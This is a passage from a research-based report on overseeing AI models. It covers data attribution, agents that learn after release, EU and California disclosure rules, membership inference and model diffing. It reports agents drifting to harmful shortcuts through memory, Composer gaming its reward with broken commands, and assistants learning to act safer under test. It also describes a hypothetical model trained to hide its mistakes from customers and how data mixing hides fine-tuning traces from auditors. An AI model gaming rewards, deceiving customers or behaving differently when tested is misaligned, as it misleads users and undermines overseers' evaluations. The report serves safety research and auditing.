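To repeat the deletions, an auditor needs the same version of the model and access to its probabilities. Companies can change the model behind a product name, which is why Liu and colleagues saved the raw outputs. Outsiders often can't get a commercial model's probabilities. The *Tokengeist* method can use an open-weight model to read the transcript instead, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate model to score the connections between sentences.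 Both are useful when nothing else is available, but a connection found by another model is weaker evidence of what caused the original answer than a deletion test on the original model.

Privacy may be the biggest obstacle. The prompt behind a bad answer could contain somebody's medical history or a client's confidential files, and the company may have promised to delete it or never to let staff read it. No attribution method can work on a deleted prompt. As a compromise, the company could run the attribution itself and show the auditor only the passages with high scores, which are usually few, but the auditor would then have to trust that the company ran it properly.

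A company's standing instructions are easier to inspect than private conversations. They are often the same for many users and needn't contain personal information, so the company could archive every version and let an auditor test it before release. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tried a similar test using a model's internal activity and an artificial set of instructions 12 paragraphs long. Eight questions were each designed to depend on a particular paragraph, and each time that paragraph had a larger share of the attribution than it did for a neutral question. Auditors would still need logs of private conversations and of anything an agent saves from them for later sessions.

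## Agents that keep learning after release

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Many agents now save information from one conversation and use it in the next. This is called continual learning, and it is hard to oversee through training data because it starts after the developer has finished filtering the data and testing the model.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, use "continual learning" more broadly and distinguish three levels: learning within a session, in stored notes that the system rereads later, and in its weights. They exclude new releases and fine-tuning that a user orders, because a person decides on those.

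The probabilities p(· | *z*, *x*) describe a system's answers to an input *x*, where *z* is everything the system has retained. In a frozen model, *z* never changes, so the same question gets the same range of answers in June as in January, for every user. In a system that keeps learning, *z* depends on what has happened to that copy.

### One bad habit in three places

Suppose a company uses a coding assistant for six months. In the first month, a developer asks for a script that checks whether the company's services are running. The assistant writes one that prints a password to a log many employees can read.

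If the assistant learns only within a session, it may repeat the mistake until the session ends, but it carries nothing into the next one. An overseer with a full record of the session can read everything the assistant learned in it, and can delete passages and rerun the session to find what caused the mistake. Because each session starts afresh, the assistant still behaves in month six like the version its developer tested.

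An assistant that keeps notes might save the procedure and follow it for months. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an assistant follows its own note about a health check and exposes credentials, although nobody attacked it. The overseer can open the notes, compare January's copy with June's and delete the bad entry. This is less certain to work than deleting every note, which restores the assistant that passed the tests because its weights haven't changed. If only the bad entry is deleted, the habit may remain in later notes or in the company's code, where the assistant may have copied it.

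If the assistant learns by changing its weights, the overseer has no entry to find. The overseer can save a copy of the weights every week, ask each copy for the same script and work out roughly when the habit began. Restoring the last good copy removes the habit, but also everything else the assistant has learned since, perhaps five months of the company's conventions. If the company also kept the interactions, it could retrain that copy on them, leaving out the bad ones. Nobody knows how to reliably edit the weights to remove only the habit, as Fazl Barez writes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026).

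### What products and research systems do now

Stored notes are already common. *DriftGuard* (2026) calls persistent memory a standard component of production agents. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* lists several forms of memory, including the summaries of earlier chats that Claude and ChatGPT keep and the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of each session.

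Learning by updating the weights is rarer, but at least one popular product does something close to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, a code editor company, trains its Composer model on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the new version before releasing it. A cycle can take as little as five hours. At that pace, Cursor would produce nearly 900 versions in six months. When Cursor compared versions on real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often after this training, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

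Composer learns after release but isn't sample-efficient. Jackson and colleagues say that the feedback is noisy and progress requires large batches, so one developer's bad habit would hardly affect the model.

Some research systems learn from much less. Google's Titans contains a small network whose weights change while the model reads, and change more when a passage is surprising. Its successor, Hope, can change nearly all its weights. Knoche describes an experiment in which researchers had models learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that learned them from its prompt lost much of the first language, while a version with some of Hope's components kept nearly all of it.

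These systems are small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model 1.3 billion, though the researchers also put Hope's components into a Llama model with 8 billion. They are also expensive to serve, because providers save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, which they can't do if each user has different weights. Knoche therefore thinks the first uses will more likely be ones where updates can be computed in advance and shared by many users, though he can also imagine companies paying for a continually updated copy of their own.

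For now, agents learn from single events mainly through notes, and from large amounts of data through their weights. A product that learned from single events through its weights would be much harder to oversee.

### Why filters and release tests lose value

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 sequence on the forum LessWrong called *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, argues that safety measures have had a "last-mover advantage". Developers filter, train and test a model, and nothing it encounters afterward changes it permanently. Safety measures lose this advantage when a model keeps learning after release, because data from its users then changes it after those measures have been applied.

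Learning after release makes filtering the training data less effective. A model trained without virology can already look up papers, so some critics consider filtering redundant. But the post points out that a model can absorb and combine only a limited amount within one session. An agent that retains what it reads could work through a whole field over several months. According to the post, filtering might still help shape a model's character early in training, but it would probably protect much less against misuse.

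A developer could also filter what the agent reads after release, but harmful material can then arrive one piece at a time. Suppose someone uploads 200 examples to a fine-tuning service, and 50 of them concern the same dangerous subject. The service's software can scan the complete dataset and detect that a quarter of it is suspicious. If the same 50 examples reach an agent over six months, among 10,000 ordinary requests, they make up about half a percent of what it reads, and each may look harmless by itself.

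How much this matters depends on who shares the updates. In a shared model like Composer, 50 examples have almost no effect among billions of tokens. In a private copy, one person might supply most of what the agent learns, but any damage stays in that copy. The worst case is a shared model that can learn from only 50 examples, because one user could then change it for everyone.

Barez says that tests expire. He describes three ways a coding assistant could change over six months without being attacked. It could learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It could learn to give in when users object to a refusal, because most users who object turn out to be legitimate. Or it could learn to recognize the formal style of a safety test and behave more carefully there than in ordinary use. If a government institute had tested the assistant for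 help with biological weapons before release, its report would describe a version no longer in use.

Chan adds that repeating the work would cost too much. Developers publish test results in a model card, a document released with the model. Both these tests and the reinforcement learning that makes a model well behaved rely on the model staying the same. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. If the models also learned from the tests, they might learn to pass them rather than to be safe.

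### How far agents have drifted

Barez limits his argument to weights and treats notes as a milder problem because someone can delete them. Being able to delete notes helps, but they can change an agent's behavior a great deal before anyone deletes them.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent three rounds of programming tasks and had it summarize useful strategies from its own work. They then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it to write harmful code. In another experiment, they gave seven models records of past cases in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, such as refunding customers who hadn't asked for a refund. They repeated both tests with a reminder that these memories were only for reference and that the agent must decide for itself.

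| Result | No memory | With memory | With memory and the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent refuses to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent succeeds in writing harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Models take the harmful shortcut (average of seven) | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The researchers wrote the histories in the shortcut cases to be tempting, so the last row shows what can happen rather than how often it does. The coding agent is more worrying, because its notes came from ordinary programming tasks.

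Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. The agent behaved steadily until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A single run with ten questions is thin evidence, but it suggests that one event can change an agent whose weights are fixed. It also shows the value of good records, since the researchers could read what went wrong.

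Changes to weights were more gradual. When Shao and colleagues trained small Qwen models for 200 steps on coding problems the models had made up, safety scores drifted downward, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful.

An agent's failures can increase for reasons other than learning. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from an employee of the energy company Enron. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated, but they also accumulated for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

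The researchers therefore saved the agent's memory at several points and tested each saved copy with the same questions, without letting the agent add to its memory during the test. They counted a violation only if the agent with memory gave an unsafe answer, the agent without memory gave a safe one, and the unsafe content came from the memory. These violations still became more common as memories accumulated, with no attacker involved. Changing the order of events made little difference, so the content of the memories seems to matter more than their order. Many of the questions had caused trouble in a trial run, so the rates don't measure how common such failures are in practice.

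### Keeping the updates readable

According to the LessWrong post, all these risks are much worse when updates are unreadable and unlimited. If an agent stores what it learns as text, a filter can check what the agent retained instead of everything it was shown. This helps with harmful data that arrives in pieces, because software can analyze six months of notes as one dataset. The post also describes readable memory as a benefit of continual learning, since it gives monitors something extra to inspect.

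*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that agents keep as little as possible by default, and that people be able to review and revoke whatever the agents do keep. This would make the assistant less useful, because it would have to relearn some of the company's conventions. Reviewers would also see a lot of private information.

A person reading an agent's notes won't always recognize a dangerous one. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested memories about a user's personality, such as impatience or a wish to save money. These memories changed the settings that agents chose for their tools when the preference didn't apply. In eight models, the rate of worsened settings was 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The researchers built their scenarios to provoke the problem. Neither extra instructions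 nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved it.

A written procedure can be just as hard to judge. Shao and colleagues used software to improve the workflow of a coding system, and the resulting workflow was to write several solutions and combine them into one answer. Although this workflow looks harmless, the system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, partly because the last step favored detailed solutions, including detailed harmful ones.

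Software can also check notes just before the agent uses them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares a request with the notes retrieved for it before the agent answers. If the monitor detects a violation, the system can drop the suspicious notes or answer without any notes. The monitor caught 97.0 and 98.4 percent of the violations in their two tests. Those figures don't count false alarms, and if these often switched off the memory, the agent would lose the benefit of having it. *DriftGuard* addresses the related problem of tracing a change in behavior to the memory that caused it.

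According to the LessWrong post, readable text updates could be enough for most office work, but the hardest research might require changes to the weights. If freely available agents with unlimited updates turned out to be much more capable, companies would be under pressure to sell such agents too.

### Limiting how far a model may drift

Barez suggests requiring a model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that was tested, and retesting it automatically if it doesn't. Deciding what to measure is hard, because a small amount of training can have a large effect on safety. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 400 conversations removed the safety behavior its method had instilled, even when all the conversations were harmless.

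Some kinds of safety training last longer than others. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned them on 10,000 ordinary instructions. Models trained to refuse with fixed phrases quickly lost the behavior, while those trained to explain why a request was harmful kept it best. Developers can therefore slow the drift before release, but they have to prepare better examples to do so.

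Developers could also repeat the safety training after each round of learning. Shao and colleagues tried this on one self-trained model, but its safety score rose only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its score before self-training. The extra training also takes computation.

Barez would prefer to monitor the mechanism inside the model that produces refusals. If researchers knew which 50 internal features were responsible, they could check that those were still intact after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. He says the methods for this aren't mature.

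*SafeEvo* (2026) reports that safety training itself changed the parts of Llama 3 8B responsible for refusals. Their similarity to the original set fell to about 0.60, where 1 means identical. The refusal mechanism can change without breaking, so an alarm that responded to any change would go off too often.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose circuit breakers, which would pause learning or restore an earlier version when a monitor can no longer predict the agent's behavior. Circuit breakers and Barez's distance limits are both still proposals.

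A more conservative arrangement is for the company to keep the learning model in-house and release frozen copies after testing each one. The LessWrong post describes this as plausible for agents with unlimited updates. Customers would get a model that matches its test report, but it wouldn't learn their conventions. Outsiders would also have little chance to examine the version that kept learning.

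### Testing again at intervals

Cursor tests every new version of Composer for drops in performance, which shows that repeated testing is practical when everyone shares a model. Jackson and colleagues describe two bad habits Composer developed. It learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because the training software discarded those attempts instead of penalizing them. It also learned to ask questions rather than make risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second habit through monitoring and changed the rewards to correct both.

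But a biological weapons test in which experts question the model takes much longer than automated coding tests and could hardly fit into a five-hour cycle. Private copies add to the work. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that testing after every update would be ideal but is infeasible for systems that change often and differently for each user. In Chan's scenario, testing each of the 500 companies' models once a month would take 6,000 tests a year, and a sudden change could still go unnoticed for a month.

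Short tests can catch large changes. If an agent's refusal rate fell to 54.4 percent, as the coding agent's did, the chance that it would still refuse all of ten harmful requests is about 0.2 percent. Small changes are much harder to detect. An agent that refuses 98 percent of the time would fail to refuse about two harmful requests in 100, but an agent still at 99.4 percent would fail to refuse at least two about one time in eight. A short monthly check could be followed by a thorough test whenever the results look odd.

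Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested a saved copy of their agent so that the agent couldn't learn from the test. A company can still go wrong if it repeatedly chooses whichever version does best on the same questions. Chan suggests metamorphic tests, which check that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a coding assistant should protect a password whether the request is relaxed or urgent, and a tester can vary the wording endlessly. She also suggests classifiers that run while the agent is in use, but says that neither method has been applied to continual learning yet and doubts that they would be enough.

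Pacchiardi and colleagues also want to test agents before release to see how they might develop afterward. Copies of an agent would work with simulated users for long periods, and testers would regularly pause the learning and measure how the copies' behavior had changed. Testers could then use the results to train a second model to forecast how a deployed agent's behavior will change.

Forecasts may fail if tiny differences grow. For example, two customer service agents could have identical histories until one happens to get a good rating for a bad refund. Even a thousand simulations that go well don't rule out a path to bad behavior, though a single one that goes wrong proves that such a path exists. The LessWrong post adds that months of realistic memories, in which one event leads to another, are hard to invent. Real notes from existing customers would make better test material, if the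 customers were willing to share them.

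## Disclosure rules that measure data by volume

Most people outside an AI company can't read its fine-tuning data or its agents' notes, so they depend on what it publishes. The European Union and California now require developers to disclose some information. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content, even if the model is free to download. The summary must follow a form that the European Commission released in July 2025.

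The form mainly serves people whose work or personal data may have been used to train a model. It requires the most detail about the largest sources, which helps a newspaper that wants to know whether a company scraped its archive. It is much less useful to someone investigating a behavior that came from a few hundred training examples.

### What developers have to disclose

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training from pretraining to fine-tuning. Developers report the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. They don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

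| Source of data | What the developer must disclose | Size threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, general description of the rest | "Large" means over 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text or images |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and its type | None |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description | None |
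| Pages the developer crawled | Crawler names and behavior, dates, kinds of site, list of domains | Top 10% of domains by amount of content (for small companies, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer) |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which products | None |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it if they are on the market, otherwise information about them | None |
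| Anything else, such as answers written by paid staff | A description in prose | None |

The boxes for total size cover very wide ranges. Olmo 3, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, belongs in the same box as a model trained on 2 billion. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion weights, are both in the box for more than 10 trillion tokens. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for choosing broad ranges over the precise figures the group had proposed.

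The 3 percent threshold works better for small corpora. A company that trains on 8 trillion tokens of public text does not have to name a dataset of 200 billion tokens. If it trained on only 100 million tokens, it would have to name any public dataset of more than 3 million, about two dozen novels' worth of text.

Developers must also describe how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. This requirement doesn't obviously cover a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, since the virology papers it removed were legal. A reader of the summary may therefore be unable to tell whether the developer filtered for safety.

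### Modified models and learning after release

A company that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it used for the modification and names the original. It has to do this only if the modification is big enough to make it the provider of a new model. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models set an indicative threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original.

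Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples falls far below that threshold. If someone took a model trained on 12 trillion tokens and trained it for three passes on 500 examples of 400 tokens each, they would use about one twenty-millionth of the original computation. They would not have to provide a summary, even if the examples completely changed how the model behaves.

Developers who keep training their own models must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a "materially significant" change. A model that changes as often as Cursor's Composer could go through hundreds of versions between scheduled updates.

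Developers don't have to report material that a model only reads in its prompt, such as retrieved documents, "unless the model actively learns from this input data". An agent that changes its weights as it works would presumably be learning in this sense, but it is less clear whether an agent that saves notes and rereads them would be.

### Enforcement so far

The duty to publish took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has since postponed parts of the AI Act, but the delays listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) concern high-risk AI systems, not these summaries. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

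The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. They included developers that hadn't published a summary.

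Compliance was very low at first but has improved. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five documents to assess in January, and none came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab's running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one.

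The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which release they used, so outsiders couldn't look up which pages it contained. The lab also grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, based on how well the developer completed the form and how much the answers help rights holders. Small open projects get most of the top marks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+. Even a summary with top marks might reveal little about why a model behaves as it does.

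### California's rule

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), in force since January 2026, suits small datasets better in one respect. It applies to any fine-tuning that "materially changes" a system's functionality or performance, however little data or computation the developer used. Someone who fine-tuned a model on 500 examples and offered it to the public could have to publish documentation. The law lists 12 items to cover, including the sources or owners of the data, how the data serve the system's purpose, and whether the developer used synthetic data. But it requires only a "high-level summary", allows general ranges for the number of data points, and doesn't require the name of the model that generated synthetic data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes early disclosures as broad and vague. OpenAI's lists categories such as public internet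 sources, licensed data and synthetic data. A federal court denied xAI's challenge to the law in March, and the company is appealing.

### Five hundred examples among 12 trillion tokens

Suppose a large European company trains a customer service model from scratch. It uses 8 trillion tokens from public datasets, 4 trillion from its own crawler, and 40 billion tokens of math problems generated by a commercial model. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on 500 conversations that the same commercial model wrote. These conversations teach the customer service model to hide its mistakes, so that if it cancels the wrong order, it tells the customer that the warehouse did it.

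The 500 conversations contain 200,000 tokens, about one part in 60 million of the training data. A correctly completed EU summary would show the following.

| Part of the form | What the company would enter | What the 500 conversations would change |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | Nothing |
| Total text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| Types of content | Web pages, books, code, math, conversations | Perhaps the word "conversations" |
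| Latest date of data collection | A month and year | Perhaps a later month |
| Public datasets | Names of those over 240 billion tokens | Nothing |
| Licensed and private data | No | Nothing |
| Crawled pages | Crawler details and the top 10% of domains | Nothing |
| User data | No | Nothing |
| Synthetic data | Yes, text, with the commercial model's name | Nothing, because the math problems already required this entry |
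| Other sources | No | Nothing |
| Illegal content | General description of filters | Nothing |

The company could fill in every line honestly without revealing that it had trained the model to deceive customers. The most useful clue is the name of the commercial model, because a model can pass on traits to another model through text that looks harmless. But the form doesn't require the company to disclose the instructions given to that commercial model, which in this case would reveal the deceptive training.

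A different source could make the conversations more visible. If they came from users, the company would have to tick "yes" under user data. If paid staff wrote them, the company would list them under other sources, where the description "example conversations written by our staff" might be enough. If the company had downloaded them as a public dataset, the dataset would be far too small to need naming.

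If the company first released the model without the conversations and later released the fine-tuned version separately, the second summary would need to cover only the additional data. It would list under 1 billion tokens of synthetic text and the model that generated it. An auditor would then know that any change in behavior came from a small dataset and could ask to see it.

Orr argues that listing what a dataset contains does little for accountability if nobody knows why the developer included it. That is true here, where the purpose of the 500 conversations matters far more than their size. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares data disclosure to nutrition facts on food. Food labeling rules make an exception for ingredients such as peanuts, which manufacturers must declare even when a recipe contains very little. That exception might be worth copying. Developers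 could list every dataset used in the final stages of training, with its size, source and purpose.

Companies would object that fine-tuning data is among their most valuable trade secrets. They could publish a short list and give the full one to regulators, but regulators would need the time and expertise to check it.

### Checking a developer's claims

The AI Office may verify that a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it doesn't check whether particular works were used in training. Maynard points out that no outsider confirms the answers.

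A provenance audit compares such claims with the developer's records or with the model itself. An auditor with access could start with the data files and the logs of each training run. If the developer recorded a cryptographic hash of every file, a short code that changes when the file does, the auditor could confirm that nobody had altered the files since. Matching hashes wouldn't prove that the developer had used those files and no others. For the 500 conversations, the auditor could also retrain a saved copy of the earlier model on them and see whether it began hiding its mistakes. Checking the rest by retraining on the full 12 trillion tokens would be impractical.

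Outsiders without this access have two technical checks, and both work better on some kinds of data than others.

### Matching text against an open corpus

If a developer publishes the training data, anyone can search it for text that resembles the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (2025), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, describes a tool that does this within seconds across several trillion tokens of the institute's training data, including the fine-tuning data.

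1. The software looks for the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longer and more unusual ones, since "on the other hand" would match millions of documents.
3. It retrieves documents that contain these passages and ranks them by how relevant they are to the whole conversation.

A match proves that the words are in the corpus, which helps in checking a quotation or finding where a false claim may have originated, but it doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. If the customer service model writes "the warehouse canceled your order by mistake", the tool might find the same sentence in an old complaint on a shopping forum. The model could have produced the sentence without that page, and the page didn't teach it to lie about its own mistakes.

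The training examples that caused an answer may also share no distinctive wording with it. The model that recommended robbing a bank had been fine-tuned on bad advice about cars, so a search for the words in its answer would probably have turned up other examples. To establish a cause, researchers still have to remove the suspected examples and retrain the model.

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

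Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data, and it can work when the corpus is secret. The test usually measures the model's loss on the text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Training on a text lowers this loss, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data.

Loss alone is an unreliable sign of whether a model trained on a text, because some texts are easier to predict than others. A standard legal disclaimer has a low loss even if the model never trained on that copy, and a poem may have a high loss even if the model did train on it. Stronger tests therefore compare the model's loss with the losses of reference models, which are similar models, some trained with the text and some without it.

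Suppose training on a text lowers its loss by *d*, and losses otherwise vary between texts with a standard deviation of *s*. If the variation follows a bell curve, someone given one seen and one unseen text will correctly pick the seen one with probability

Φ(*d* / (*s*√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These invented figures show how much depends on *d* and *s*:

| Situation | *d* | *s* | Correct picks |
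|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, loss alone | 0.05 | 0.5 | 53% |
| One pass, compared with reference models | 0.05 | 0.1 | 64% |
| Many passes, loss alone | 1.0 | 0.5 | 92% |

Real results for models that saw each text about once resemble the first two rows. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tested models with between 160 million and 12 billion weights, and most attacks barely beat guessing. They attributed this to the huge training sets, the small number of passes, and the blurry line between seen and unseen documents, which share many phrases. They also found that some earlier attacks had looked successful because the unseen texts in those tests were newer than the seen ones, so the attacks could succeed by detecting differences in date instead of membership.

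Reference models help only somewhat. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues trained many of them, with up to a billion weights each. In realistic settings, the equivalent of the "correct picks" figure stayed below 70 percent. Many verdicts on individual texts depended so much on randomness in training that they were no better than a coin flip. Such a test would be weak evidence that a company had used a particular article.

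Evidence about a large collection can be much stronger, because averaging over many articles makes small differences detectable. With the figures in the first row, comparing 5,000 seen articles with 5,000 similar unseen ones would give an average difference of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01. A newspaper could therefore get a clear answer about its archive, while a freelance writer with one article couldn't. The newspaper would need unseen articles of the same kind and period, and these may be hard to find if the company scraped everything.

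### What repeated training does to memorization

Many methods for learning from less data train repeatedly on a small corpus, as the contestants in *NanoGPT Slowrun* do, and repetition generally makes models memorize more. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) reported that models were more likely to recite passages that appeared more often in their training data, and that larger models recited more. In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes (*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, 2024). The model could then recite 84 of the articles word for word.

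Membership inference should therefore work better on such models, and both Duan and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues found that it improved with more passes. But the number of repetitions isn't a reliable guide by itself. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues hid made-up sentences in books before training a model with 1.3 billion weights. Medium-length sentences repeated 100 times could not be detected. Longer ones repeated 1,000 times could be, and about 75 percent of the picks were correct. Those copies were scattered through a very large corpus, whereas in a tiny corpus little other text comes between repetitions.

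The best methods for learning from a small corpus also reduce memorization. The strong weight decay that Kim and colleagues used makes a model less likely to learn details that help with only one document, which are what membership inference detects. If stronger weight decay reduced *d* in the last row of the table from 1.0 to 0.2, correct picks would fall from 92 to 61 percent.

So repeated passes should make membership inference easier, and heavy regularization should make it harder. The memorization experiments described here don't show which effect is larger in a highly sample-efficient model, because none of them used the contest's combination of methods. Researchers could find out by running the same membership test on the contest's baseline and its record-holder, since the training text is public and FineWeb has plenty of similar text that the models never saw. If the record-holder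 were no easier to test, better learning would have made the model more capable without making its training data easier to check.

Membership inference might work quite well on the 500 customer service conversations, since developers often train on a fine-tuning set several times. But the test requires the text being checked, and only the company has the conversations. An outsider could guess their topics but wouldn't have the wording. An auditor who obtained the conversations would learn more by reading them and retraining the model than by running the test.

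## Auditing the finished model instead of its data

An auditor who can't get the 500 customer service conversations may still be able to get the model fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the auditor can study that change without knowing which examples caused it.

### Subtracting one model from another

Model diffing means comparing a model's internals before and after training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried a simple version on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty of these had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that professional bakers use butter straight from the freezer. Six were trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and six had learned to keep a secret word in a guessing game. The last had learned a preference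 for cats from lists of numbers.

The method needs both versions of the model but none of the fine-tuning data.

1. Run both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At a layer halfway through each model, record the internal activity at each token, which is a long list of numbers, and subtract the original model's list from the fine-tuned model's.
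3. Average the differences over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
4. Decode the average into words. One way is to give the model a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again, then insert the difference at the end. The model's next word shows roughly what the difference means to it.
5. Steer with the average. Add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model answers 20 everyday requests, using the largest multiple that still gives coherent answers.

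Averaging over many texts shrinks whatever depends on the particular text. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activity by 1 unit in the same direction on every text, and by another 10 units in a random direction that differs between texts. In any single text, the random shift hides the constant one. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the random part by a factor of 100, to 0.1 units, which makes the constant shift easy to see.

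For the cat-loving model, the ten most likely words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote of "a cozy cat coffee". This was only one model, but the result suggests that an auditor can sometimes find a trait in a model's weights that is not visible in its training data.

### What an investigator could work out

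Minder and colleagues then gave the decoded words and steered answers to an investigating agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. The agent could also ask both versions of the model a limited number of questions. For comparison, other agents saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests.

| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Models with the general subject identified | Models with a detailed description |
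|---|---|---|---|
| Activity differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activity differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the differences did better without asking any questions than the other agent did after asking 50. A weaker agent, tested once, did just as well with the differences (97 percent) but much worse without them (12 percent), so reading them takes little skill.

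Identifying the general subject is an easy test, however. An agent passed if it worked out that a model had trained on medical text, even if it didn't notice that the advice was bad. The agent reliably detected something wrong from the differences alone in three of the six models trained on bad advice. Finding the words "order" and "warehouse" in the customer service model would surprise no one. The auditor needs to know that the model hides its mistakes, and would probably have to question it to find out.

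### Why narrow training is easy to read

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every document in a dataset is about cake, a model can lower its loss by always favoring cake, even on unrelated texts. Minder and colleagues tested this by resetting the fine-tuned model's activity to the original model's values only along the direction of the trace. The model then got worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents. Two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if this kind of bias had been making those predictions worse. The third had changed too much for a clear result.

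Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA, so the trace isn't a product of that shortcut.

The strength of the trace depends on the number of training examples. The false-fact models had each trained on 40,000 documents. When the researchers taught a small Qwen model two of the false facts with fewer documents, the trace became much weaker, but the model was also less likely to treat the facts as true, and a model that has learned less probably carries a weaker trace.

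This leaves open the case that matters most for sample-efficient models, in which a few examples teach a behavior completely. The trace might be faint because the model needed few updates, or strong because the examples had a lot in common and the model learned them well. Paulo and colleagues produced most of the misalignment by repeating just 59 of 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Comparing that model with one trained on all 5,900 would test whether the trace is as easy to read.

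Mixing ordinary data into the training set hides the trace. When Minder and colleagues added as few as 4,000 web pages to the 40,000 false documents, the trace weakened considerably. With 40,000 pages, no agent's average grade was above the minimum for identifying the general subject. In one small Llama model the trace disappeared almost at once, though that model also absorbed less of the false information. Mixing ordinary conversations into the bad advice weakened the trace less. The agent still did better than one that could ask 50 questions but couldn't see the differences, and the models remained misaligned.

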